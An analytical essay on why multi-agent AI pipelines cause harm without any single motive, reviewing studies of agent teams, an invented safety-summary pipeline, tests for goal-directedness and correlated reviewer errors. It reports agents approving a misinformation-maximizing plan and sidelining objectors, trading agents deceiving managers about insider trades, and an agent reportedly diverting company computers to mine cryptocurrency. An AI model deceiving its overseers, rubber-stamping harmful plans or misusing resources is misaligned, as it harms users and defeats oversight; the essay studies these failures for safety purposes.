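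Reviewers often failed to catch such mistakes. In one case, a coding agent that had received no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximized it and asked a second agent to approve the plan. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself but approved the plan without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and did not compare a ticket with their own work. Their checks were too narrow, like the reviewing call's check in the safety-summary pipeline, but here the second agent already had the information it needed to notice the problem.

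In the consultancy, by contrast, some agents recognized that a request was unethical and said so by email. Shen and colleagues report that other agents ignored the objectors and sometimes left them out of later conversations. The communication director then heard mostly from agents willing to help.

Ignoring refusals works much like selecting drafts. Suppose an agent working alone would refuse a request 60% of the time. If an organization of eight such agents ignores every refusal, the client goes without a proposal only when all eight refuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all eight refuse is 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. Agents built on the same model are likely to refuse together more often than this, but the organization would still refuse less often than its members do.

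Some agents saw the problem and stayed in the conversation, but only added warnings to the unethical plan or suggested ways to defend it. Shen and colleagues attribute this to helpfulness, since models trained to help users also tend to accommodate one another. Divided knowledge cannot excuse these agents, because they saw the problem. The bank had requested strategies it could defend against claims of predatory lending, so the aim of protecting the bank may have come from the prompt. It could still be a matching motive.

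The gap in ethics scores therefore includes both harm from agents that lacked a fact and harm from agents that had it and went along anyway. Structural secrecy explains only the first kind, and an investigator still has to replay the individual calls to tell the two apart.

### Changing the organization and changing the model

To test whether the arrangement of the agents mattered, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy. These had from 3 to 16 agents and varied in who reported to whom, who could email whom and how specialized the roles were. Some agents also had prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics. Versions with a larger share of agents without such prompts did clearly better on ethics and worse on business. Hierarchies, and arrangements in which everyone communicated through a hub, did slightly worse on both. Dividing the task among several agents had a large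 effect in the main experiment, but rearranging them did not reliably help.

The choice of model mattered much more. The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1, and estimated the effects with a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × *team* + β₂ × *new* + β₃ × (*team* × *new*)

Here *team* is 1 for an organization and 0 for a single agent, and *new* is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. For a single Opus 4.1 agent, every term except β₀ disappears. β₁ is the effect of moving from one Opus 4.1 agent to a team of them, and β₂ is the effect of replacing one Opus 4.1 agent with one Opus 4.5 agent. The interaction term, β₃, measures how much the effect of using a team changes with the new model, so the effect of using a team with Opus 4.5 is β₁ + β₃. (For the consultancy, the regression also allows each scenario its own average.)

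| Ethics score | Effect of a team, Opus 4.1 (β₁) | Interaction (β₃) | Effect of a team, Opus 4.5 (β₁ + β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.438 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.147 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | Not significantly different from zero | About the same as for Opus 4.1 |

The gap between teams and single agents nearly closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, a single Opus 4.5 agent scored 0.213 higher on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent, and teams improved by about as much. An Opus 4.5 team was therefore probably at least as ethical as a single Opus 4.1 agent, but still less ethical than a single Opus 4.5 agent. Someone who looked only at the team's improvement could wrongly conclude that organizing agents into a team no longer mattered.

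The business advantage also shrank, from 0.550 to 0.062 in the consultancy and from 0.163 to 0.013 in the sepsis task. This suggests that teams using the older model gained much of their advantage by doing things the newer model was less likely to do. Shen and colleagues suspect that additional alignment training caused the difference, because Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 for safety as an agent, but the two models may also differ in other ways.

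Despite their averages, Opus 4.5 organizations also produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores, notably for an auto plant trying to get around emissions limits and for a campaign to influence voters. In the software tasks, ethics scores fell as the team grew from one agent to eight. This is hard to reconcile with the near-zero gap on the sepsis task, unless the news task accounts for most of the decline.

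Among the three other models, Shen and colleagues report similarly large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4, but none for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, which left less room for a team to do worse. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, so their organizations barely functioned. Neither result shows that GPT models work together safely. All five models date from 2025, and the gap may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

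Shen and colleagues leave remedies to future work but suggest monitoring agents or organization-wide constraints. A monitoring agent would need information that the other agents lacked, and its objections would need to have consequences. Some agents in the consultancy already objected, but the others could ignore them.

### The trading team

*When Agents Collude* compares single agents with teams in a simulation of insider trading. An agent managing a portfolio sees a public recommendation to hold a stock and learns privately of a coming merger. It decides whether to trade, explains the decision to a manager, and answers a direct follow-up question. No prompt tells it to use the private information or hide it.

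In the team version, Maya gathers and passes on market information, Noah recommends a strategy, and Elena decides and reports to the manager. The researchers tested seven open-weight models, with 100 runs for each combination of four system prompts and five kinds of pressure. They measured three steps that have to happen for a deception to persist.

| Step | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trade on the private information | 35.4% | 68.2% |
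| If it traded, give a deceptive report | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| If the report was deceptive, keep deceiving when questioned | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All three | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The last row is the product of the other three. If the teams had traded as rarely as single agents but otherwise behaved as they did, the result would have been 0.354 × 0.914 × 0.998, or 32.3%. Nearly all of the increase in persistent deception therefore came from teams trading more often. Teams were barely more likely than single agents to lie about a trade once they had made it. It would be better for an investigator to ask why the teams traded so often than to focus on collusion, as the paper's title does.

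The team's roles may explain part of the increase. Maya's job includes passing on private information, so she can treat the merger tip as ordinary work, and Elena then receives it with a colleague's recommendation. A better control would be a single agent that played all three roles in turn, like the lone consultant who simulated a discussion. Without that control, we can't tell whether the increase comes from having several agents or from the job descriptions the researchers gave them.

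Despite the division of labor, Elena received everything Maya and Noah had written. She therefore had the facts that made her report false when she hid the reason for the trade. One model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote in its private reasoning that it had to "formulate a deceptive response." Written reasoning is not conclusive evidence of motive, but this case clearly differs from Employee A's honest mistake.

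Under the strongest pressure, which the researchers call existential, ethical instructions restrained single agents much better than teams. With the ethical prompt, the rate of persistent deception was 80% for teams, 71 percentage points higher than for single agents. With a prompt that encouraged ruthlessness, the gap under the same pressure was only 19 points, presumably because single agents were already deceiving often. How much less safe a team looks than a single agent therefore depends on the instructions.

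The researchers also tested a remedy that changes the model but not the team. They trained a small model on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. They then had larger models, already trained on similar examples, write their own answers, and trained these models further to move their word probabilities toward the small model's.

| Persistent deception | Single agents | Teams |
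|---|---|---|
| Original models | 31% | 62% |
| Trained on honest examples | 16% | 30% |
| Further trained to match the small honest model | 6% | 15% |

The final teams deceived less often than the original single agents, but still two and a half times as often as the final single agents. The gap between teams and single agents narrowed from 31 percentage points to 9. Better individual agents made the teams safer but didn't eliminate the effect of working in a team. These results all come from one simulated scenario, and an automated judge classified the outcomes.

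### When groups make little difference

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found much smaller effects. In a preregistered experiment, he tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks covering bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). He ran each model directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored evaluations. On average, the multi-agent scaffold lowered measured safety by 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin he had set in advance for treating results as equivalent.

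A scaffold called map-reduce, which splits a question among several workers and then merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. Gringras traced part of the problem to how the scaffold split up multiple-choice questions. It usually dropped the answer options, so the workers wrote free-form answers. The merging call, which still had the options, then had to choose one based on those answers.

In a follow-up experiment on five models, three workers each received the whole question. On multiple-choice items, the combined answers earned credit on 772 of 1,100, the same number as when the models answered directly. On open-ended versions, the figures were 837 with the extra workers and 843 without. Giving every worker the whole question largely removed the difference, which fits the idea that lost information had caused it.

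But lost information can change a group's score without changing how it behaves. Removing the answer options from otherwise identical questions, and scoring the answers with a method suited to free-form text, shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. If a group scores worse, an investigator therefore has to check whether it behaved worse or only answered in a form that the grader scored differently.

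The effects also differed widely among models, which the averages obscure. On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average change for these two models was an increase of only 1 point.

Gringras also reports that the choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. When each outcome is a pass or a fail, however, a large change in risk can explain very little of the variation. Suppose single agents fail 20% of tests and teams fail 30%, with equal numbers of each. The overall failure rate is 25%, so the variance of the outcomes is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875, while the variance between the two groups is 0.05², or 0.0025. Working in a team would then explain 1.3% of the variation, even though teams fail 50% more often. By the same calculation,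 the doubling of persistent deception in *When Agents Collude* explains only about 10% of the variation in outcomes across the two kinds of run.

The findings therefore conflict less than they seem to. On a short benchmark question, a group has few chances to lose an instruction over many messages or to leave out an objector, and the agents usually have nothing to gain from a bad answer. In the consultancy and trading desk experiments, the agents had both the opportunity and an incentive to go wrong. Those experiments also used mostly older models, and the results for Opus 4.5 suggest that this matters. Benchmark results for a bare model may apply fairly well to a system in which every call includes the whole question, but they are much weaker evidence about a system that divides up a long task with money at stake.

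### Separating the selector from the division of labor

The shop can make the same comparison for its safety summaries. Suppose one agent receives all the notes for each of 1,000 products, then writes and checks a single summary. Reviewers find that 70 of these summaries leave out a serious hazard, compared with 210 from the pipeline. The division of labor may not explain this difference, because the pipeline also writes five drafts and publishes the one with the highest predicted approval.

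The investigator can separate the two by having the single agent also write five drafts, then applying both selection methods to each system's drafts.

| Summaries that leave out a serious hazard | Draft chosen at random | Draft chosen by approval score |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 70 | 190 |
| Pipeline | 80 | 210 |

The approval score adds 120 misleading summaries for the single agent and 130 for the pipeline, so it has about the same effect in either system, with no sign of a meaningful interaction. Dividing the work adds only 10 or 20, which could easily be chance. If the shop replaced the pipeline with one agent but kept the approval score, it would still publish about 190 misleading summaries.

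## Deciding whether the whole system has a goal of its own

If the investigator has examined every call and every person involved in the shop's pipeline and found no matching motive, it is reasonable to ask whether the pipeline itself has a goal.

### The case for group agents

Philosophers have debated the same question about companies. In 1979 Peter French proposed that a company can be a moral agent in its own right because it has an internal decision structure, a set of procedures for making decisions. Rich (2016), in *The Moral Agency of Corporations and its Implications for Criminal Law Theory*, defends a version of this view. On this view, when employees follow those procedures, we can properly redescribe their actions as the company's. For example, when a clerk signs a purchase contract that the board has approved, the company has made the purchase.

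The scaffold has a similar role in the invented safety-summary pipeline. Of the five drafts, only the one it publishes counts as the pipeline's statement to the parent. This establishes whose statement it was, but not whether the statement had a purpose.

For Christian List and Philip Pettit, in their 2011 book *Group Agency*, a group agent needs more than a decision procedure. It must be organized so that it can be said to hold beliefs and goals of its own and act on them. They mean this literally. Pettit writes in *The Conversable Responsible Corporation* that corporations count as agents "in a straightforward sense." One of the main arguments for this view starts from a puzzle about voting.

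Suppose the shop replaces its single reviewing call with three, gives each one all the notes on the heater, and has them vote on two statements. The scaffold publishes the summary if a majority accepts both.

| | "The claim is supported" | "The risk is immaterial" | Would publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

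The scaffold publishes the summary, although only Reviewer 1 would have done so. All three reviewers voted sincerely and reasoned correctly from their own opinions. If they had voted directly on whether to publish, they would have rejected the summary by two votes to one.

The puzzle need not be rare. Suppose each of the three reviewers accepts each of the two statements 70% of the time, independently. A majority then accepts a given statement with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 0.784, and majorities accept both with probability 0.784², or about 61.5%. A single reviewer accepts both 49% of the time, so in a direct vote, a majority would support publishing 48.5% of the time. The pipeline would therefore publish about 13% of all summaries even though most reviewers would vote against publishing them.

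Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem entirely. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can accept every consistent set of votes, count all voters equally, treat all questions alike and still guarantee complete and consistent group judgments. A group that wants consistent positions has to give up one of these conditions, for instance by letting the votes on some questions settle the answers to others, as the shop's scaffold does.

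So the pipeline can reach a judgment that most of its members reject. The reviewers' votes and the counting rule fully determine this result, and nothing about it is mysterious. Rich likewise says that a group agent involves "no new metaphysical stuff." But the puzzle does not show that the pipeline has a goal. A system with a goal must be sensitive in some way to the effects of its actions, and a counting rule need not be. The scaffold would have counted these six votes the same way even if publishing the summary had been certain to ruin the shop.

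### Doubts about corporate agency

Alan Strudler doubts that massive companies such as Amazon, ExxonMobil or Volkswagen can do wrong. In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency* (2023), he argues that even if some groups are moral agents, it makes little sense to count corporations among them. He rejects French's and Pettit's arguments and concludes that we should not criminally prosecute corporations. According to Rich, the legal philosopher John Finnis goes further and thinks that only individual humans are rational and that any talk of rational corporate agency is metaphor.

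Strudler's objection allows that a company can have goals, since something can pursue a result without being an appropriate target of blame, as a chess program does when it plays for checkmate. Rich disagrees with Strudler about companies, but she too treats moral agency as a separate question from rational agency. Finnis's objection, however, extends to goals. He could say that "the pipeline pursues approval" is just shorthand for a long description of scores and prompts. That may be so, but an investigator can still use the shorthand to predict what the pipeline will do if circumstances change, and then check the predictions.

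In Dan Davies's view, a corporation can make decisions without having a mind with motives. *The Unaccountability Machine* (Davies, 2024) takes up an argument from the 1950s by Stafford Beer, a founder of management cybernetics, that we should regard organizations as artificial intelligences whose decisions can be distinct from their members' intentions. In a passage quoted in Goodreads' *The Unaccountability Machine Quotes*, Davies describes material meant for ironic adults that a system showed more often to children. Engagement had at some point become the system's purpose, and separate decisions had settled how to achieve it, so the system could show children the material without anyone having decided that they should see it.

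In that passage Davies equates a system's purpose with what it does. This is a useful corrective to mission statements, but it is too broad as a definition of a goal, because a pipeline that regularly crashes would then have crashing as a purpose. Davies also makes a more demanding claim, quoted in New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024), that organizations tend to restructure themselves so that less personal responsibility attaches to what they do. This is his opening hypothesis, and he soon softens it. We could test it if a new law made executives answerable for committee decisions. If companies then stopped moving decisions into committees, they had probably been doing so because of the protection committees gave. If they carried on, the committees were probably a side effect of growth.

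List extended the idea of group agency to AI in 2021. He treated companies and AI systems as two kinds of non-human agents that can pursue goals, and tentatively suggested that either might be a responsible agent under certain conditions. The comparison suits composite systems especially well, since a pipeline is both a group and an AI system. Even if List is right that such systems can be agents, an investigator still has to find out whether a particular pipeline is one.

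### A test based on adaptation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't require settling the philosophical dispute. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions, if those actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe fails the test, because it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit passes, because it would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

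Let *m* stand for the way a system's actions affect some outcome, such as reader approval, and let π(*m*) be the policy the system settles on once it has had a chance to respond to *m*. In simplified form, the system is an agent with respect to that outcome if there is some other way for its actions to affect the outcome, *m*′, such that

π(*m*) ≠ π(*m*′)

Kenton and colleagues add two checks. In the first, the investigator stops the system's actions from affecting anything. If the system was adapting because of the effects its actions would have, the adaptation should disappear. In the second, the investigator cuts the link between the outcome and whatever it leads to. If the system pursues the outcome for its own sake, the adaptation should continue.

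They illustrate this with a mouse on an icy floor. The mouse ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If the cheese is instead usually on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change will go left. The mouse also adapts if the ice starts to send it the wrong way more often than not, but only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese, so the cheese is its goal and its position is a means to it.

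By this standard, a system can correct for disturbances without being an agent. A thermostat can make up for an open window, but if an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore don't count a thermostat alone as an agent, but they do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently if the heater cooled the room. Similarly, a trained model with a frozen policy generally isn't an agent in their sense, but the training process that produced it is.

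To find out whether the shop's pipeline has a goal, an investigator has to change how omissions affect approval, then wait to see how the pipeline responds. Finding that it gets around a new rule about hazards would not be enough.

Analyzing a system part by part can also miss a goal. In a common design for learning systems, a part called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and a part called the actor takes the action the critic rates highest. Taken separately, the critic aims only for accurate predictions, and the actor only follows the critic's ratings. Kenton and colleagues describe a plausible-looking analysis that treats the critic as the only agent and wrongly concludes that nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. A simpler diagram that replaces the two parts with one decision-maker shows the goal. An analysis could miss a goal in the same way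 if a monthly call accurately reports what readers like and a set of writing calls follows that report.

### A measure of goal-directedness

Kenton's test gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses a number to express how goal-directed a system is. The paper shares two authors with *Discovering Agents* but criticizes the earlier method for depending on how the modeler labels the variables. Two versions of essentially the same mouse example can give different answers about whether the mouse is an agent.

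Their measure is the amount by which assuming a goal improves predictions of what a system does, compared with guessing at random. For a single choice among *k* options, it is the average of

ln *q* − ln(1/*k*)

where *q* is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the option the system chose. The prediction comes from the model of a goal-seeker whose level of competence best fits the observed behavior, so a clumsy system can still count as having a goal.

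If a mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average of ln *q* is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A random guess between two directions gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

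A high score is better evidence when the goal is hard to reach. MacDermott and colleagues measured ideal behavior in a small simulated world, then lengthened the target region from one square to four. The score with respect to reaching the target fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more kinds of behavior now did well. Similarly, if readers approve of nearly every honest summary, high approval ratings are little evidence that a pipeline is pursuing approval.

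The investigator should also measure the pipeline against something outside it, such as readers' approval. If the set of possible goals is flexible enough, any system that always responds the same way to the same input gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore don't think it would be very insightful to measure a language model against the text it produces. They also say that observational data alone are not enough, so measuring the pipeline against an outside outcome requires experiments.

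The measure also describes behavior only under the conditions observed. Suppose a selector chooses between two summaries for each product and 90% of the time picks the one readers prefer. Its score with respect to approval is 0.37. If readers' preferences then reverse for every product and the selector's choices stay the same, it picks the preferred summary only 10% of the time but still scores 0.37, because the measure gives reliably missing a target the same score as reliably hitting it. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version that would give the second case a negative score. Checking whether the selector changes its choices after the reversal, as Kenton's test does, is more informative for the shop's question.

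### Four versions of the pipeline

The investigator can apply that test to four versions of the safety-summary pipeline:

- **One-off accident.** The writing calls have plenty of room, and the shop picks a draft at random. Very occasionally a draft leaves out a hazard.
- **Stored drift.** The shop still picks drafts at random, but each month a call revises the style page to match recent summaries, whether or not readers liked them.
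- **Fixed selector.** The style page never changes. The shop picks drafts by an approval score that it fitted to readers' clicks two years ago and has not updated.
- **Rewritten prompts.** The shop picks drafts by the same old score, but each month a call compares popular summaries with unpopular ones and revises the style page accordingly.

For each version, the investigator runs two copies for six months with paid test readers. As in the earlier test of the selector, one group reads only the summaries, and the other reads the complaints first, so in the second group leaving out a hazard lowers approval instead of raising it. The inputs to the writing calls and the monthly call don't identify the group. The table gives invented results for the last month.

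| Version | Hazards omitted per 1,000 summaries, ordinary readers | Hazards omitted per 1,000 summaries, informed readers | Does it adapt, and through which part? | Does the pattern survive replacement of any one call? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off accident | 2 | 3 | No | There is no pattern |
| Stored drift | 180 | 184 | No | Yes, because the style page preserves it |
| Fixed selector | 210 | 206 | No | Yes, because the score preserves it |
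| Rewritten prompts | 260 | 40 | Yes, through the monthly revision of the style page | Yes, if the new call does the same job |

Only the version with rewritten prompts adapts. The investigator checks this by shuffling the approval figures among the summaries before they reach the monthly call, so that a summary's content can no longer affect its rating. If the two groups then have similar numbers of omissions, the pipeline had been responding to approval. If omissions still fall for the informed readers, the cause is something else, such as complaints leaking into the calls' inputs.

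This version therefore has approval as a goal in Kenton's sense. Leaving out hazards is a means to that goal, and the pipeline largely stops doing it when it no longer wins approval. The investigator can also check whether approval is only a means to sales, by running the test where summaries can't affect what anyone buys. The monthly call never receives sales figures, so the pipeline should keep adapting to approval. A manager who cared only about sales would lose interest in approval under those conditions, so the pipeline and the manager can have different goals even when the same summary serves both.

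The shop's original pipeline also has a goal by this test, because it revises its style page by comparing popular summaries with unpopular ones. But having a goal in this thin sense doesn't require the pipeline to understand that a parent will be misled, and it falls well short of the intent that a fraud prosecution would need.

The fixed selector is the easiest version to misjudge. Its output looks as purposeful as that of a system with a goal, but it would keep choosing the same kind of summary long after readers had come to dislike it. Like the thermostat, it may belong to a larger system that does adapt. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to make recommendation software safer by having it maximize predicted clicks instead of real ones. If the predictions come from past users' clicks, a change in how people react will change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The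 same would be true of the shop if it refitted its score every month. The investigator should therefore ask who updates the score, how often, and from what data. An employee who runs the update as a routine chore can enable the whole system to adapt without caring what the score favors.

The length of the test matters for the same reason. A two-week test could miss adaptation in the version with rewritten prompts, because the monthly call might not have run yet.

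The last two columns of the table have to be read together. Drift and a fixed score both survive the replacement of any call, so survival alone is not evidence of a goal. A system can also adapt because a single part does. In the earlier example, the orchestrator model withheld complaints to keep approval above 90%. The pipeline would have passed Kenton's test, but replacing the orchestrator with an honest one would have ended the pattern, so the goal was the orchestrator's.

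Several parts may also share a goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mistake two agents with the same goal for one, as it does with a person and a robot that are both trying to satisfy the person's preferences. If the replay test shows that each writing call misleads readers to win approval, the pipeline's adaptation adds little to what the investigator already knows. When replacing a call, the investigator should use a different model, preferably one that has passed the replay test, because another run of the same model would have the same tendency and so would not reveal the shared goal. The case for a goal of the whole system is strong only if the pipeline adapts, no individual call has a matching motive, and the adaptation continues no matter which call the investigator replaces.

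### Goals kept in text and structure

People who discuss unwanted goals in AI usually look for them in a model's weights. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from the nonprofit AI safety laboratory LawZero, uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behavior that the designers did not explicitly specify. It traces this behavior to training, in which a model first learns to imitate human writing, much of which expresses goals, and reinforcement learning then pushes it to pursue those goals more coherently. LawZero contrasts this with explicit agency, in which engineers run a model in a visible loop that prompts it to keep acting until a task is done.

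The version of the pipeline with rewritten prompts doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its loop is visible in the scaffold, and the shop chose approval as the target. But nobody specified that summaries should leave out hazards, and the tendency to do so need not be in any model's weights. As a remedy, LawZero proposes a model that never acquires drives of its own because its training rewards only accurate estimates of what is true. Such a model might well prevent the failures the essay describes, including an Alibaba agent's reported diversion of company computers to mine cryptocurrency. It would help the shop less because the shop's summaries were already true.

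A language-model agent can also acquire goals outside training, from the developer's or user's prompt or from its own reasoning during a task. What it learns later can change how it interprets a goal it already has. Investigators can look for many of these goals in saved text, but in the shop's case every piece of text may look harmless. The style page might include the line "start with what people will enjoy about the product," and the monthly call's instructions might be only to learn from popular summaries, with no mention of hazards in either. The goal lies in the arrangement that turns readers' clicks into instructions for the next month's writers.

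The investigator can extend the earlier-memory test by restoring the original style page and then letting the pipeline run. If omissions drop and stay low, the later version of the page had been preserving an old mistake. If they drop and then climb back over several months, the pipeline is rebuilding that version. Ordinary drift could cause a similar climb, but the investigator can use the test with informed readers to distinguish the two, because drift doesn't depend on what readers approve of.

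A tendency in the weights may disappear when the shop changes models, but the monthly revision will continue with the next model. A more capable model may even be better at inferring what readers like, and so pursue their approval more effectively.

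## Where the comparison with companies fails

The investigator has borrowed many ideas from the study of companies, but a company is made up of people with wages, fears and consciences, while a pipeline is made up of model calls. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that because of this difference, theories of corporate responsibility can't help us decide whether an AI system is morally responsible for anything.

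Bhargava and Velasquez were answering writers who argued that if the law can punish a corporation, which isn't human, it can punish a robot too. They accept this as a point about the law, which can treat anything as responsible and has in the past held pigs, rats and snails criminally responsible. But they deny that it shows anything about moral responsibility.

According to one argument, a company acts only through people, so any corporate wrong falls into one of two cases. In the first, some of the people who brought it about are morally responsible. The company then has an excuse, because it could only do what its members made it do, like someone whose brain a neuroscientist has rigged to make him commit a crime.

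If none of a company's employees is responsible for a wrongful act, someone who blames the company must show that the company's own attitudes caused the act in the right way. Bhargava and Velasquez imagine a Mafia don who plans to shoot a rival at a wedding. Before he can, the toddler in his arms kills the rival with a loaded gun it mistakes for a toy. The don has not murdered anyone, even though he wanted the rival dead, because the toddler caused the death. Bhargava and Velasquez think that defenders of corporate responsibility have not explained how a company's intentions produce the acts of its blameless employees. They argue that a theory of AI responsibility doesn't face this problem because an AI agent acts by itself.

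One of Bhargava and Velasquez's examples is less convincing. A racist programmer builds a program that approves mortgage loans, and the program continues as before even after he gives up his racist beliefs. They argue that a racist company, by contrast, would change if all its members reformed, because they would remove the racist policies. That is plausible for policies whose effects the members can see. But NASA lost Columbia in 2003 in much the same way as it lost Challenger in 1986, even though different people were in charge of the shuttle. Organizations can therefore resemble the loan program more than Bhargava and Velasquez allow.

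Composite systems also cast doubt on their premise that "AI agents are not made up of sub-agents." They were contrasting employees with motherboards and computer chips, but an orchestrator model that makes plans and assigns work is much more like an agent than a chip is. Their conclusion may still hold, because their argument depends on members who can deserve blame, and nobody has shown that a model call can.

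An investigator who compares AI systems with companies only to explain causes can accept the whole argument. The false certificate came about because Employee B knew of the conflict and Employee A did not. That explanation doesn't involve blame, and it would work equally well if A and B were programs. But the comparison works only if the same cause is present in both cases. If a teller kept quiet for fear of losing her job, her fear can't explain a similar silence in a model call, which has no job to lose.

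The Mafia don example also applies here. Suppose a manager at the shop hoped the safety summaries would leave out hazards, but every omission was caused by a word limit that someone else had set years earlier. The manager's wish matches the result but didn't cause it, and replacing the manager would not change the summaries.

### Reviewers that miss the same faults

Companies often have several people check the same work. If each of five reviewers misses a fault 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If the five reviewers are calls to one model with the same input, they may all miss the same faults, and the chance that all five miss a fault can be as high as 20%.

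Whether extra runs help depends on why the model misses 20% of faults. If it misses each fault at random in one run out of five, then five runs are as good as five independent people. If it always misses one kind of fault, and that kind makes up a fifth of all faults, extra runs add nothing. The investigator can tell which is happening by running the model 50 times on each of several known faults.

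Real models fall between these extremes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on questions with one true and one false answer. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70. To express what this costs, the researchers used a formula for the number of independent forecasters that *N* correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

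*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent copies. Adding more copies barely raises that number, because it can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, and a market of forty did no better.

The table applies the formula to five reviewers who each miss 20% of faults. The chance that all five miss a fault is calculated by assuming that the reviewers all succeed or all fail together in a share of cases equal to the correlation, and err independently in the rest.

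| Correlation between errors | Independent reviewers that five are worth | Chance that all five miss a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 20% |

Other patterns of error with the same correlation give different results. If faults vary smoothly in how hard they are to spot, a correlation of 0.4 gives about 4% instead of 8%, which is still more than a hundred times the figure for independent reviewers.

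Part of the correlation comes from training. Preference optimization trains a model to give answers that people prefer or that a scoring model rates highly, and in one family of models it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Training a model to give more pleasing answers may therefore also make its copies' mistakes more alike. Begin and colleagues warn that their questions test popular misconceptions, which could inflate the correlations.

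Using models from different companies is only a partial remedy, because the errors of different models are still correlated (0.40 in the same study). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would almost never all be wrong on even one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed do not remove the shared errors.

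People share errors too. Kohli's corresponding figure for human annotators was between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. NASA's reviewers failed to challenge assumptions that the whole booster group shared. Companies and AI systems therefore differ in degree, but the difference is large enough to matter.

Some reports of correlation need more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. More generally, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models can agree more than chance predicts just because the same questions are easy for both.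 Kohli tried to allow for this by using disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall, but questions that are easy for people may be hard for models.

The reason for the correlation makes no difference to a parent who reads the heater summary, because a warning that every reviewer overlooks is lost either way, but it matters to whoever has to fix the pipeline. A different model may help if the reviewers share a weakness from training, but probably won't if the fault is hard for any model to detect from the notes.

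When calls share weights, checks that look separate fail together, so harm without a motive is more likely and agreement among calls is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. But shared weights can also make a motive easier to find. If one writing call misleads readers to win approval, other calls to the same model with similar instructions probably do too, whereas one bank teller's dishonesty is little evidence about the other tellers.

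### Jobs, memory and training

Unlike an employee, a call has no wage or career to protect. It therefore lacks one common source of matching motives, such as the wish to please a customer that may have led Thiokol's managers to hide their engineers' objections. But the risk of losing her job over a false certificate also gives a clerk a reason to ask around before signing it. Unless training or instructions give a call some equivalent reason, it may do exactly what it was assigned and check nothing else, which makes harm without a motive more likely. The cause can also be harder to find, because the shop usually can't see what its model's training rewarded, whereas an investigator can read a company's bonus scheme. And no call will be available to testify years later, as the former teller Simona Wong did against the Bank of New England.

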